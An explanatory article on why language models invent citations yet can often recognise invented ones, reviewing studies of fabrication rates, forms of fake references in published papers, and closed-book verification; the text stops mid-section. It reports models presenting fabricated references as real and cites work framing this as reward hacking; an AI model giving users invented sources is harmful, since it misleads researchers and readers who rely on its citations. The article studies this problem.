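# Why language models invent citations they can recognise as false

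## What a citation asks of a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often supply references to books and articles that nobody wrote. The title sounds right and the journal usually exists, but a search for the work finds nothing. Newer models still do this. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports a fabricated reference in 35.3% of responses from the five models it tested that were first released in 2026. Yet when the same model is shown an invented reference and asked whether the work exists, it can often, though not always, answer correctly that it does not. The gap between how well a model produces references and how well it checks them depends on what each task requires.

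### How a model produces text

Software splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K.

The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, in a step called sampling. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Because the draw is usually random, the same request can produce a different reference each time.

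Multiplying the next-token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole string. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, write this with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log D(t₁ … tₘ) = Σ log D(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A language model writes a title by sampling from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Software can use the same kind of probabilities to score a title that somebody else has typed. A chatbot user who asks "does this paper exist?" gets a sampled yes or no and doesn't see that score.

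The probabilities come from the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to make each token that really came next more probable. This objective doesn't check for truth, so it rewards predicting a common falsehood as much as predicting an equally common fact. In post-training, developers use sample dialogues and human or automated ratings to turn the resulting text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Models still invent references after post-training, although Kalai and colleagues note that several post-training methods reduce the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

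Each time a reference appears in the training text, it slightly changes weights that also serve every other subject, and neither stage stores papers in a separate table. After many such changes, the model is likely to reproduce the reference token by token. After only a few, it mostly retains how titles in the field sound and which surnames go with the field. The weights can also hold only a limited amount. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models, some on random data with no pattern to learn, and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits across studies. At 3.6 bits, a billion parameters hold roughly 450 megabytes. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model may have far more parameters than there are articles in the world and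 still lose some of those articles, because the parameters have so much else to encode.

Language models seem to reproduce a reference more accurately the more often it appeared in their training text. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggest five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 by hand. The model tended to reproduce references to papers with more than about 1,250 citations almost word for word, while references to less cited papers had more errors and more variation. The threshold may differ for other models and fields. GPT-4.1 also made mistakes with well-known work. It attributed to Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". They wrote two heavily cited papers with nearly identical titles, and other people wrote surveys of the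 same subject. The output blends these records, whereas a database would have returned one of them or none.

### Two meanings of hallucination

Researchers call this kind of output hallucination, but they use the word in two ways. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, mean fabricated text with little or no grounding in the training data, while Kalai and colleagues mean plausible falsehoods. Some output fits only one of these definitions. If the training data repeats the myth that people use 10% of their brains, a model that repeats it is wrong but grounded. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo when asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date but faithful to the data. Bang and colleagues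 reserve the word "factuality" for agreement with the world, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction. A model could also put together a title that happens to exist although the training data never contained it, which would be ungrounded but not false. Agrawal and colleagues found such cases to be quite rare.

The two meanings mostly coincide for citations, which is a large part of why researchers like to study them. Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, but publishers want people to find their articles, so a title that appears nowhere on the web probably wasn't in the training data either. Agrawal and colleagues labelled titles by searching for them in quotation marks on Bing. On a sample of 100 titles, each of four computer scientists agreed with these labels at least 99 times.

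The exception is becoming more common, though. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A future model trained on those papers could reproduce such a reference exactly, and the reference would be false even though it was grounded in the training data.

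In practice, a citation counts as fabricated if its title matches no existing work, and as misattributed if it points to a real work but gets the authors, journal, year or identifier wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, but includes a wrong title among the possible errors in citing a real work. Any such distinction needs a rule for titles that almost match. Agrawal and colleagues' annotators accepted a title missing only the word "an" from its subtitle, but rejected one missing the whole subtitle.

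### Why each part is hard

A citation is made up of arbitrary facts, which Kalai and Vempala distinguish from systematic facts that follow from a rule. Anyone who has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having seen that pair before. But no rule gives a stranger's birthday, and the 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one.

The title has the most room for error, because a field's vocabulary allows a practically unlimited number of titles and researchers have used very few of them. Authors come next, since any handful of surnames from the field makes a believable list. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found models recombining real-sounding names, and also pairing plausible venues (the journal or conference) with titles that those venues never published. A specialism may have a few dozen venues and even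 fewer plausible years. Niimi found no relation between how often a paper had been cited and whether GPT-4.1 got its year right. He suggests that the model picks a year from the period when the topic was busy. An identifier such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to an article) or a PubMed number, by contrast, indicates almost nothing about the contents, and a wrong digit leads to another paper or to nothing.

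*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports error rates by part for 2,736 references on orthopaedic questions. The PubMed number was wrong in 37.28% of them, the title in 30.70%, the journal in 18.90%, the authors in 16.23% and the year in 7.24%. Since the graders counted only 7.13% of the references as fabricated, most of the wrong titles must have been distorted versions of real ones. The low error rate for years is consistent with there being few plausible years to choose from, although a guess from the topic alone would be unlikely to be right nine times in ten.

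Small error rates also compound. If a model got each of five parts right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole citation right only 59% of the time. In practice errors cluster, because a model that gets one detail of a famous paper right tends to get the others right too.

None of this makes invented citations inevitable. Kalai and Vempala point out that most references appear in many places, including other papers, CVs and indexes, so a model has had several chances to learn them.

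### One invented paper and one real one

Niimi also asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The output included a nonexistent paper whose title begins like that of a real paper on the subject.

| Part | Invented by GPT-4.1 | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Title | RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis |
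| Authors | Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra, Sikora | Fader, Hardie, Lee |
| Venue | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | Journal of Marketing Research |
| Year | 2010 | 2005 |
| Volume and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | 42(4), 415–430 |

Much of the invented column is real or close to it. Chitturi and Raghunathan are marketing researchers who published together in 2007, though GPT-4.1 gave both of them the wrong initials. The journal exists, and the volume number is about right for 2010, since the journal had reached volume 14 by 2013.

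"Give me a paper on RFM analysis" requires the model to write the citation itself. Niimi had specified a style that puts the authors first, so GPT-4.1 had to produce surnames before it had written a title. Later, after "RFM and CLV: Using", the unusual phrase "Iso-Value Curves" was one possible continuation among blander ones such as "Customer Data". (That step is reconstructed from the output, not measured.) The model gives the real paper's full citation only if it gets every choice right.

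When a user asks "Does this paper exist?", the model has to verify a title the user has supplied. It should answer yes for a real title and no for an invented one, and it can do both without producing an author or date. A model that always answered yes would also be right about real papers, so a fair test needs both real and invented titles.

The two requests differ in the number of possible answers, the information in the prompt, whether the model can say no, and whether an outside record is available.

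A model asked for a citation must choose from all plausible citations, while a model asked whether a citation is real only has to choose between yes and no. Random guessing would answer the yes-or-no question correctly half the time, but it would almost never produce the citation for the Fader paper.

A model asked to verify a citation sees the full title, which is a much richer cue than the topic it sees when asked to generate one. The title can also mislead the model, since an invented title consists of familiar pieces. Agrawal and colleagues found that asking directly whether a paper exists tended to fail for plausible-sounding titles, such as those of surveys.

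A model can answer "no" when asked whether a paper exists, but a request for five papers presupposes that there are five to give. Niimi requested his 100 records in a fixed data format with no added explanation. The prompt let the model leave uncertain fields blank, but he considers that it effectively ruled out "I don't know". Even explicit permission to decline does not always prevent guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

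Access to an outside record changes the task more than anything else. Closed-book verification relies on the model's weights alone, while lookup consults a source such as PubMed, Crossref (a registry of DOIs) or a web search. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in the citations of legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 with search caught 82.8% of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than without it. It caught every non-existent case but only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free legal databases often lack the official page numbers. Software can also search before the model writes a citation, so comparing closed-book generation with verification by lookup mostly measures the value of the database.

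### Measuring the errors of a judge

A judge of citations can pass a fabricated citation as real (false acceptance) or flag a real one as fabricated (false rejection). Agrawal and colleagues asked ChatGPT three times, in separate sessions, who wrote a given title. They scored the agreement between the answers from 0 to 1 and took high agreement as a sign that the work exists. "Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries: Technological Challenges and Solutions" scored 1, a false acceptance, because only the first half is a real title. "Advanced Logic Synthesis" scored 0, a false rejection, because the work is real.

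Moving the cut-off score reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so researchers often report a measure that needs no cut-off. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen real reference scores above a randomly chosen fabricated one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model answers "yes, it exists" nine times out of ten for the Fader paper and three times out of ten for the invented one. The model has ranked that pair correctly, and an AUC of 0.8 means it ranks 80% of such pairs correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4 reached 0.887 when Agrawal and colleagues asked it directly whether its own references existed.

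AUC also doesn't account for the base rate, the share of candidates that are fabricated before anyone checks them, but users have to. If 35 references in a list of 100 are fabricated, the base rate is 35%. Suppose a judge passes 10% of fabricated references and flags 10% of real ones. Given 1,000 references, 350 of them fabricated, it flags 315 fabricated references and 65 real ones, so about five in six flags are correct. It passes the other 620, of which 35, or 5.6%, are fabricated. This percentage is called the false discovery rate.

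The same judge would flag mostly real references in published literature, where fabrications are rare. The PubMed audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000, according to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre. In 24,000 such references, the judge would probably catch the one fabrication but also flag about 2,400 real ones. The audit's automated system was correct in 91% of its flags. If that figure holds for the final count, the system wrongly flagged about four real references in every million.

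## How often models invent citations, and in what form

Invented references are far more common in models' own output than in published papers. In September 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published the fullest recent measurement of model output, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*.

### Sixty-nine passages and 26 models

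Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. The original reference was fabricated in 50 passages and real in the other 19. They then asked 26 models from eight developers for the complete missing reference, including a PubMed number or DOI. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026, and none had web search. The researchers used two wordings of the prompt, repeated the runs, and tested two temperatures where a model allowed it, which produced 24,518 usable responses.

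A script searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. It treated any title with a similarity of at least 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a possible match, and a person then ruled out near-matches to different papers. No language model took part in the scoring. Any real paper counted, even if it wasn't the reference that the researchers had removed.

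In 55.4% of responses, the title matched no real paper. The margin of error runs from 50.2% to 60.5%, which the researchers computed by resampling passages because responses to the same passage resemble each other. Another 30.9% of responses named a real paper and gave at least one identifier that led to it, and 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier. Models declined in the remaining 1.7%. Only 14.9% of all responses had every detail right, so about 28% named a real paper but got a detail wrong or left out a usable identifier.

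The pooled rate depends heavily on which models the researchers happened to include. Ten of the 26 show the spread (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Released | Fabricated | Declined | Real paper, working identifier | Authors correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 | 61.2 | 0.1 | 24.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 47.1 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 33.6 | 0.1 | 51.1 | 46.0 |
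| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 76.6 | 28.7 |
| Ministral 3B | Dec 2025 | 98.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 18.5 | 0.3 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| Mistral Small | Mar 2026 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | Apr 2026 | 40.2 | 0.2 | 49.0 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2 | 52.1 | 34.8 | 73.5 |

The 35.3% figure for 2026 releases comes from the last five models in the table. Mistral Small produced about half of their fabrications, and without it the rate would be about 24%. Size seems to matter more than release date. For every developer with models of different sizes in the test, the smallest model named the fewest real papers. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, went from 0.9% with 8 billion parameters to 12.9% with 235 billion. This is consistent with the limit on how much a given number of weights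 can hold, although larger models also differ in their training.

### Declining to answer

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, on the grounds that it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic details. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and no other model reached 3%.

Opus 4.8 produced 45% fewer fabricated references than Opus 4.6, which hardly ever declined, but it also produced 55% fewer real references with working identifiers. This is about what we would expect if it had declined at random. If it had declined exactly when it was about to invent a reference, its remaining answers would have contained almost no fabrications. The comparison is rough, because the two models may differ in what they know as well as in how readily they decline, but it provides no evidence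 that Opus 4.8 could tell in advance which references it would get wrong.

### Right paper, wrong co-authors

When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the rest. The scoring rule required every listed name to match the surname and first initial of the true author in that position, but it gave full credit for stopping early with "et al.", so the model could have avoided many of these errors by naming only the first author.

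The high scores for journal and year are partly a selection effect, because a model that can produce a paper's identifier has usually learned the rest of its record fairly well. Among real papers without a working identifier, the journal was right in 67.7% of cases and the year in 65.0%.

Topaz and colleagues didn't test why models get first authors right more often than later ones, but a likely reason is how researchers cite papers. In running text, researchers refer to a paper by its first author ("Smith et al."), and many reference styles shorten long author lists. The first author's surname therefore appears near the paper's subject in training text much more often than the fourth author's.

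Models also differ in how often they name the right authors for a real paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers with working identifiers about equally often, but Opus got the authors right for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet for 28.7%. As a result, 54.6% of all Opus 4.6 responses were correct in every field, the best result of any model, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5.

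### What the 26-model figures leave open

The choice of passages may have raised the fabrication rate. Nearly three-quarters of them already had an invented reference in print, perhaps because no obvious paper supports the claim. The published results don't give a separate rate for the 19 passages whose original reference was real. The titles the models invented had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the invented titles in print, and the identifiers almost never matched, so the models weren't simply repeating the old fabrications.

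The prompt also demanded a complete reference, which chatbot users don't always do. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) found that merely asking for citations makes post-trained open-weight models fabricate more. The number of responses per model ranged from 382 to 1,378, but giving each model equal weight barely changed the overall rate (54.7%). A real paper missing from all four indexes would count as fabricated, but this probably didn't happen often, since the search found 548 real works from outside biomedicine.

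Nobody checked, however, whether the real papers supported the passages that cited them, so the share of citations an author could use may be well below 14.9%.

### Models released since July 2026

The newest models may invent far fewer references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a *Nature* report on an analysis of 50 known quirks of language models. The researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 on prompts that had once exposed each quirk. Nearly half the quirks had mostly disappeared, and new models almost never attributed information to nonexistent academic sources.

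That is hard to reconcile with fabrication rates of 10% to 71% for models from the first half of 2026. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, and it is unclear from the UA.News report whether the models could search the web. The prompts may have been easier, since a model can choose famous papers when asked about a familiar topic, but not when filling a gap in a specialised passage. Developers may also have trained their models on the published examples.

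### What an invented citation looks like

Published papers show which invented citations get past authors and reviewers. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, ran its citation checker on 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its staff reviewed the flagged citations and found 100 probable hallucinations in 53 papers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted these hallucinations by their most prominent defect.

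He classed 66 as total fabrications that didn't overlap with any real work. One was an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Another 27 were partial corruptions, which mix real and false details. A reference to the MuSR reasoning benchmark, for instance, had the right title but left out two authors, added a false one, and gave the wrong conference and year. Four citations had a valid identifier that belonged to a different paper, and two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname". The last paired a plausible title with the surname of a real researcher on that subject.

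Not all of Ansari's partial corruptions are misattributed citations, meaning real works cited with wrong details. One named the researchers who wrote a 2020 paper on power systems but gave a title they never used, so it counts as a fabrication under the title test.

His percentages need some care because he coded the citations alone, and because the checker flags references that it cannot find, so it could more easily miss a real title with one wrong co-author. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education research, identified 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. Its example has a real title and the correct conference, but all four authors are wrong.

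Ansari also reports that all 100 citations combined several kinds of failure, which he describes as a strategy for getting past reviewers. But his procedure assigned each citation both a primary and a secondary category, which made this result almost inevitable.

The forms make more sense as products of next-token prediction. Of the 66 total fabrications, 50 had a secondary code for a title that suits the field but belongs to no paper. We would expect such titles from a model that has learned how titles in a field sound but has no particular paper to reproduce. "No overlap" is probably too strong, though, since an invented title can share half its words with a real one, as GPT-4.1's version of the Fader paper did.

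Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match the authors named in nonexistent references to real researchers. They succeeded less often than with ordinary references, so many of the names are probably invented. But the researchers they matched had published 68.8% more papers than those in comparable real references and had been cited 58.3% more often. Prolific, much-cited researchers appear more often in the training text, which would make a model more likely to produce their names.

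Ansari found working identifiers on nonexistent papers as a secondary feature in 29 citations. Guessing could explain these identifiers, which otherwise look like the best evidence of deliberate disguise. An identifier on arXiv, the preprint server, consists of the year, the month and a running number, and PubMed numbers also run in sequence, so almost any number in the right range belongs to some paper. In the 26-model test, one model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics, a mismatch that guessing the number could produce.

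At least one of the 100 citations had already appeared in a preprint by other researchers, who later corrected it. The false reference was to a computer-vision paper whose title begins "Neuralrgb-d". Ansari suggests that a model had learned the reference from that preprint. The NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves, or the same model could have invented it twice.

### From model output to published papers

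Zhao and colleagues searched for invented references among 111 million citations in 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove references to non-academic sources and help repair badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for any titles still unmatched. Some real references always fail such a search because of odd formatting or poor indexing. The researchers therefore took the share of unmatched titles before the spread of language models as the normal failure rate and used only the excess to estimate how many references were invented, without labelling individual ones.

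By August 2025 the excess had reached:

- 0.27% of references in a sample from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles
- 0.21% on the biology preprint server bioRxiv
- 0.39% on arXiv
- 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences

Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented citations in these four collections in 2025. Their method would also count growth in other hard-to-find references, such as obscure reports. However, the excess was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports attributing it to invented citations.

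The PubMed audit, which Topaz also led and *The Lancet* published, found far fewer fabricated references. It covered open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP reports that the audit's rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The audit found 4,046 in total over more than three years, about half the 8,140 that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. At the end of 2025, the audit's rate works out at roughly 0.013% of the references checked, about a twentieth of Zhao's figure.

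Much of the difference probably comes from which references each team could check. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the Lancet audit examined only references with a PubMed number, 97.1 million out of 125.6 million. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so the audit included an invented reference only if it carried another paper's number. The team also estimated how many of its flags were correct but not how many fabrications it missed, so its count is best read as a minimum.

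Even Zhao's higher figure is less than a hundredth of the 35.3% for 2026 models, mainly because the two rates cover different sets of references. In the 26-model test, a model wrote every reference without help. In a published paper, authors take most references from their own reading, databases or earlier papers, and many AI tools now search before they cite. If 35% of unaided model references are fabricated, fewer than one published reference in a hundred would have to come unchecked from such a model to produce an excess of 0.27%. If authors catch half of the fabrications, the figure rises to about one in 65.

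Rates per paper are higher than rates per reference, because a paper with 40 references has 40 chances to contain a false one. Even so, in the latest weeks covered by the Lancet audit, only one paper in 277 had a fabricated reference, because most papers contain either no unchecked model output or none that the audit could detect.

Zhao and colleagues regard laboratory rates as an upper bound because the experiments leave out the people who catch errors. Most of that catching must happen before submission, because later checks remove few invented references. They estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references sent to arXiv get past its moderators. When they followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

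Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted a false citation, which got through several rounds of review before an editor noticed it. *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (Columbia Nursing, 2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, including corrections or retractions, by the time of the audit.

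## How well models recognise invented citations

The claim that a language model can recognise its own invented references goes back to a study by Agrawal and colleagues, released in 2023 and published in 2024. They tested whether a model could sort its own references into real and invented ones without a database or search engine. They reasoned that if it could, its weights must hold information that the model doesn't use when it writes the references.

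### Direct and indirect queries

Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science. They asked each model for the titles of five existing references on each topic, for a total of 1,000 titles per model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They labelled each title real or fabricated using an exact-match search on Bing, and asked each model to judge only its own titles.

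A direct query asks whether the title exists. Agrawal and colleagues tried three wordings. One only asked the question, another added that a language model had produced the reference, and a third also showed other references for comparison. They asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and scored the title by the share of answers containing "yes".

For an indirect query, Agrawal and colleagues asked the model in three separate sessions who wrote the work. They then had the same model rate the overlap between each pair of author lists from 0 to 100, and averaged the ratings. They counted an answer that wasn't a list of names as no overlap.

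The idea comes from police interviewing. Detectives question witnesses separately and ask what a suspect was holding, not whether it was a gun, because two people can easily agree by accident on a yes-or-no question. In the study's example, a model can answer "yes" every time it is asked whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists. When asked who wrote it, the model named Mark Braverman and three others in one session, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another, an overlap of 0.

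The indirect score measures only whether the answers agree with each other. Nobody checked each list against the true authors, so a model that gives the same wrong names three times gets full marks.

### GPT-4 did well and small models did not

GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of the titles it generated, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. Among the Llama 2 models, the 70-billion-parameter version fabricated 66.2%, the 13-billion version 76.7% and the 7-billion version 68.3%.

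GPT-4 was also good at judging its titles. The plainest direct question gave an AUC of 0.887 and the indirect query 0.878, a negligible difference. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama, the indirect query worked better than any direct one. Averaging the scores from both kinds gave the best results for every model. But Agrawal and colleagues report that their procedures were "not effective" for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llamas, and the smallest Llama did worst of all.

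They also list the indirect scores of 30 fabricated and 30 real titles from each of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A user who accepted any title scoring above 0 would accept 4 of GPT-4's fabricated titles and reject 2 of its real ones. With ChatGPT, the user would accept 7 fabricated titles and reject 8 real ones. The samples are small, and the cut-off looks good partly because it was easy to pick after seeing the scores. One label also looks doubtful, because Bing found nothing for "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy" but a manual search turned up a work with exactly that title.

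Direct questions tend to fail on plausible titles, such as those of surveys, while the indirect query is vulnerable to near-copies of famous books, because the model can consistently give the real book's authors. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. In two of three sessions, it attributed the invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization" to John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

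The indirect query also rejects real works when the model has learned the title but not the authors. "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing" scored 0 for this reason, although GPT-4 had produced it correctly.

### What a check of this quality does to a list

Suppose such a check catches 80% of fabricated titles and wrongly rejects 20% of real ones. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but they are roughly what an AUC of 0.887 would allow if the scores of real and fabricated titles followed bell curves of equal width.

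GPT-4's 1,000 titles include 468 fabricated and 532 real ones. The check removes 374 of the fabricated titles and 106 of the real ones, leaving 520 titles, of which 94 are fabricated. This reduces the fabricated share from 46.8% to 18%, but it also discards about a fifth of the real titles.

If only 10% of 1,000 titles are fabricated, the check flags 80 of the 100 fabricated titles and 180 of the 900 real ones, so 69% of the flagged titles are real. Deleting every flagged title would reduce the fabricated share from 10% to 2.7%, but would remove more than two real references for every invented one removed. The check therefore becomes less useful as models get better at producing references, unless it improves too.

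### Does the fault lie in generation?

Agrawal and colleagues generalise from GPT-4's results, arguing that if a model can identify its own inventions, the problem may be rooted in how it generates text and not in its training or what it has learned. They put this cautiously in places, writing that changing the generation procedure can certainly help but that it is "less clear" whether training needs to change.

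Part of this is right. GPT-4 judged its titles with the same weights that had produced them, and with no outside information. Software that asked GPT-4 about each title and dropped the doubtful ones would deliver a cleaner list without any retraining. Some of the fabrications were therefore avoidable with what the model already had. (The method was too expensive for everyday use. The experiments cost $412 in total, including the Bing searches.)

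But a model that can reject a false title may not be able to recall a real one to replace it. If a model has learned only three papers on a topic and a user asks for five, even a perfect check would only cut the list to three. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could have produced a shorter, more accurate list, but not whether it could have filled the gaps with real works, since a model may recognise a title it could not have recalled unaided.

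Some of the study's results also point to gaps in what the models had learned. ChatGPT produced a real title, "Advanced Logic Synthesis", but couldn't name its authors consistently. A better way of choosing tokens would not supply names that the weights don't contain. The smaller models were bad at recognising invented citations as well as at generating real ones, so there is little evidence that they had unused knowledge a better procedure could draw on. GPT-4 attributed an invented book to Hillier and Lieberman, which looks like a confusion in the stored information itself.

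Generation and training are also less distinct than they sound, because post-training shapes when a model declines, how it responds to a request for five references and whether it checks itself before answering. A developer could change the software around the model to use the information that Agrawal and colleagues found, or train the model to act on it.

### A ten-model audit

A larger study, Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), gives some further evidence, though it needs careful reading. Naser gave ten models three kinds of request on 101 topics in engineering, biomedicine, climate science and AI. He asked them to list at least eight papers on a topic, to choose five from a list of candidate papers he supplied, or only to explain the topic. Software then compared each citation with Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored from 0 to 100 how well its title, authors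 and year matched a real record.

Naser counts any citation that scored below 80 as hallucinated, which gives rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of these citations probably refer to real works. About 58% of them scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, it found that 71 were real. With a cut-off of 65, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%.

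The explanation prompts served as a control, and Naser's instructions for them told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. Naser concludes from this that requests for citations cause the fabrication, but the result shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite, not what they would do if a user asked a question without mentioning citations.

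His open requests told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and also to list at least eight. At the stricter cut-off, 55.0% of the citations still failed to match when he asked for the most influential papers, and 74.1% when he asked for recent ones. The two instructions conflict whenever a model has learned fewer than eight papers on a topic. Even so, telling the models to be confident was not enough to keep doubtful papers off the list, whatever information they can draw on when asked to judge a title.

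Naser also found that repeated citations were more likely to be real. When a model gave the same citation in at least two of three runs of a prompt, it matched a real record 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for citations that appeared in only one run. Citations were also more likely to be real when several models gave them. Titles from a single model matched 16.5% of the time, those from two models 87.4%, and those from three or more 95.6% by one of his counts and at least 91.8% by another. Filtering citations by repetition or agreement doesn't require a model to act as a judge, and these results fit the view of Agrawal and colleagues that a different generation procedure could produce more accurate references from the same weights.

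The supplied lists probably make both filters look more effective than they are. Across all requests, 41.7% of citations failed to match, but the rates for open requests alone were 55.0% and 74.1%. The total must therefore include easier citations, which can only have come from the lists. A paper copied from a list is real, and it is likely to appear again in other runs and other models' answers. For open questions, agreement between runs or models is probably a weaker sign that a citation is real than Naser's percentages suggest.

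He also trained a small classifier on 27 features of the citation text, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and whether the citation included "et al.". The classifier had no access to any database or record of which papers exist, but it still reached an AUC of 0.876, and 0.834 on models whose citations it had not seen in training. The citations that failed to match had an average of 1.81 authors, compared with 2.07 for the others, and only 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the others.

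This shows that a judge can do well without remembering any papers, so GPT-4's 0.887 might partly reflect rejecting titles that sounded generic. The comparison is loose, though, because Naser's classifier learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples and used authors and years, which the titles in the earlier study lacked. Its labels also depended partly on how well the authors and year matched, and the papers copied from supplied lists may have had a recognisable format. The indirect query's results are harder to explain by style alone, since a generic-sounding title gives a model no reason to name the same three people in every session.

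### Closed-book verification in 2026

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested more recent models on a benchmark for citation verifiers. The benchmark's main public set contains 1,119 references in BibTeX format. Of these, 513 are real, mostly papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, and 606 are faulty. The faulty references include fabricated citations and real papers listed with the wrong details, such as the wrong authors or conference. The researchers made most of the faulty references by altering real records with a program, had language models write some, and collected others from published papers.

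Each model received the whole entry and, without tools, classified it as valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The rates below exclude the uncertain answers, which were rare.

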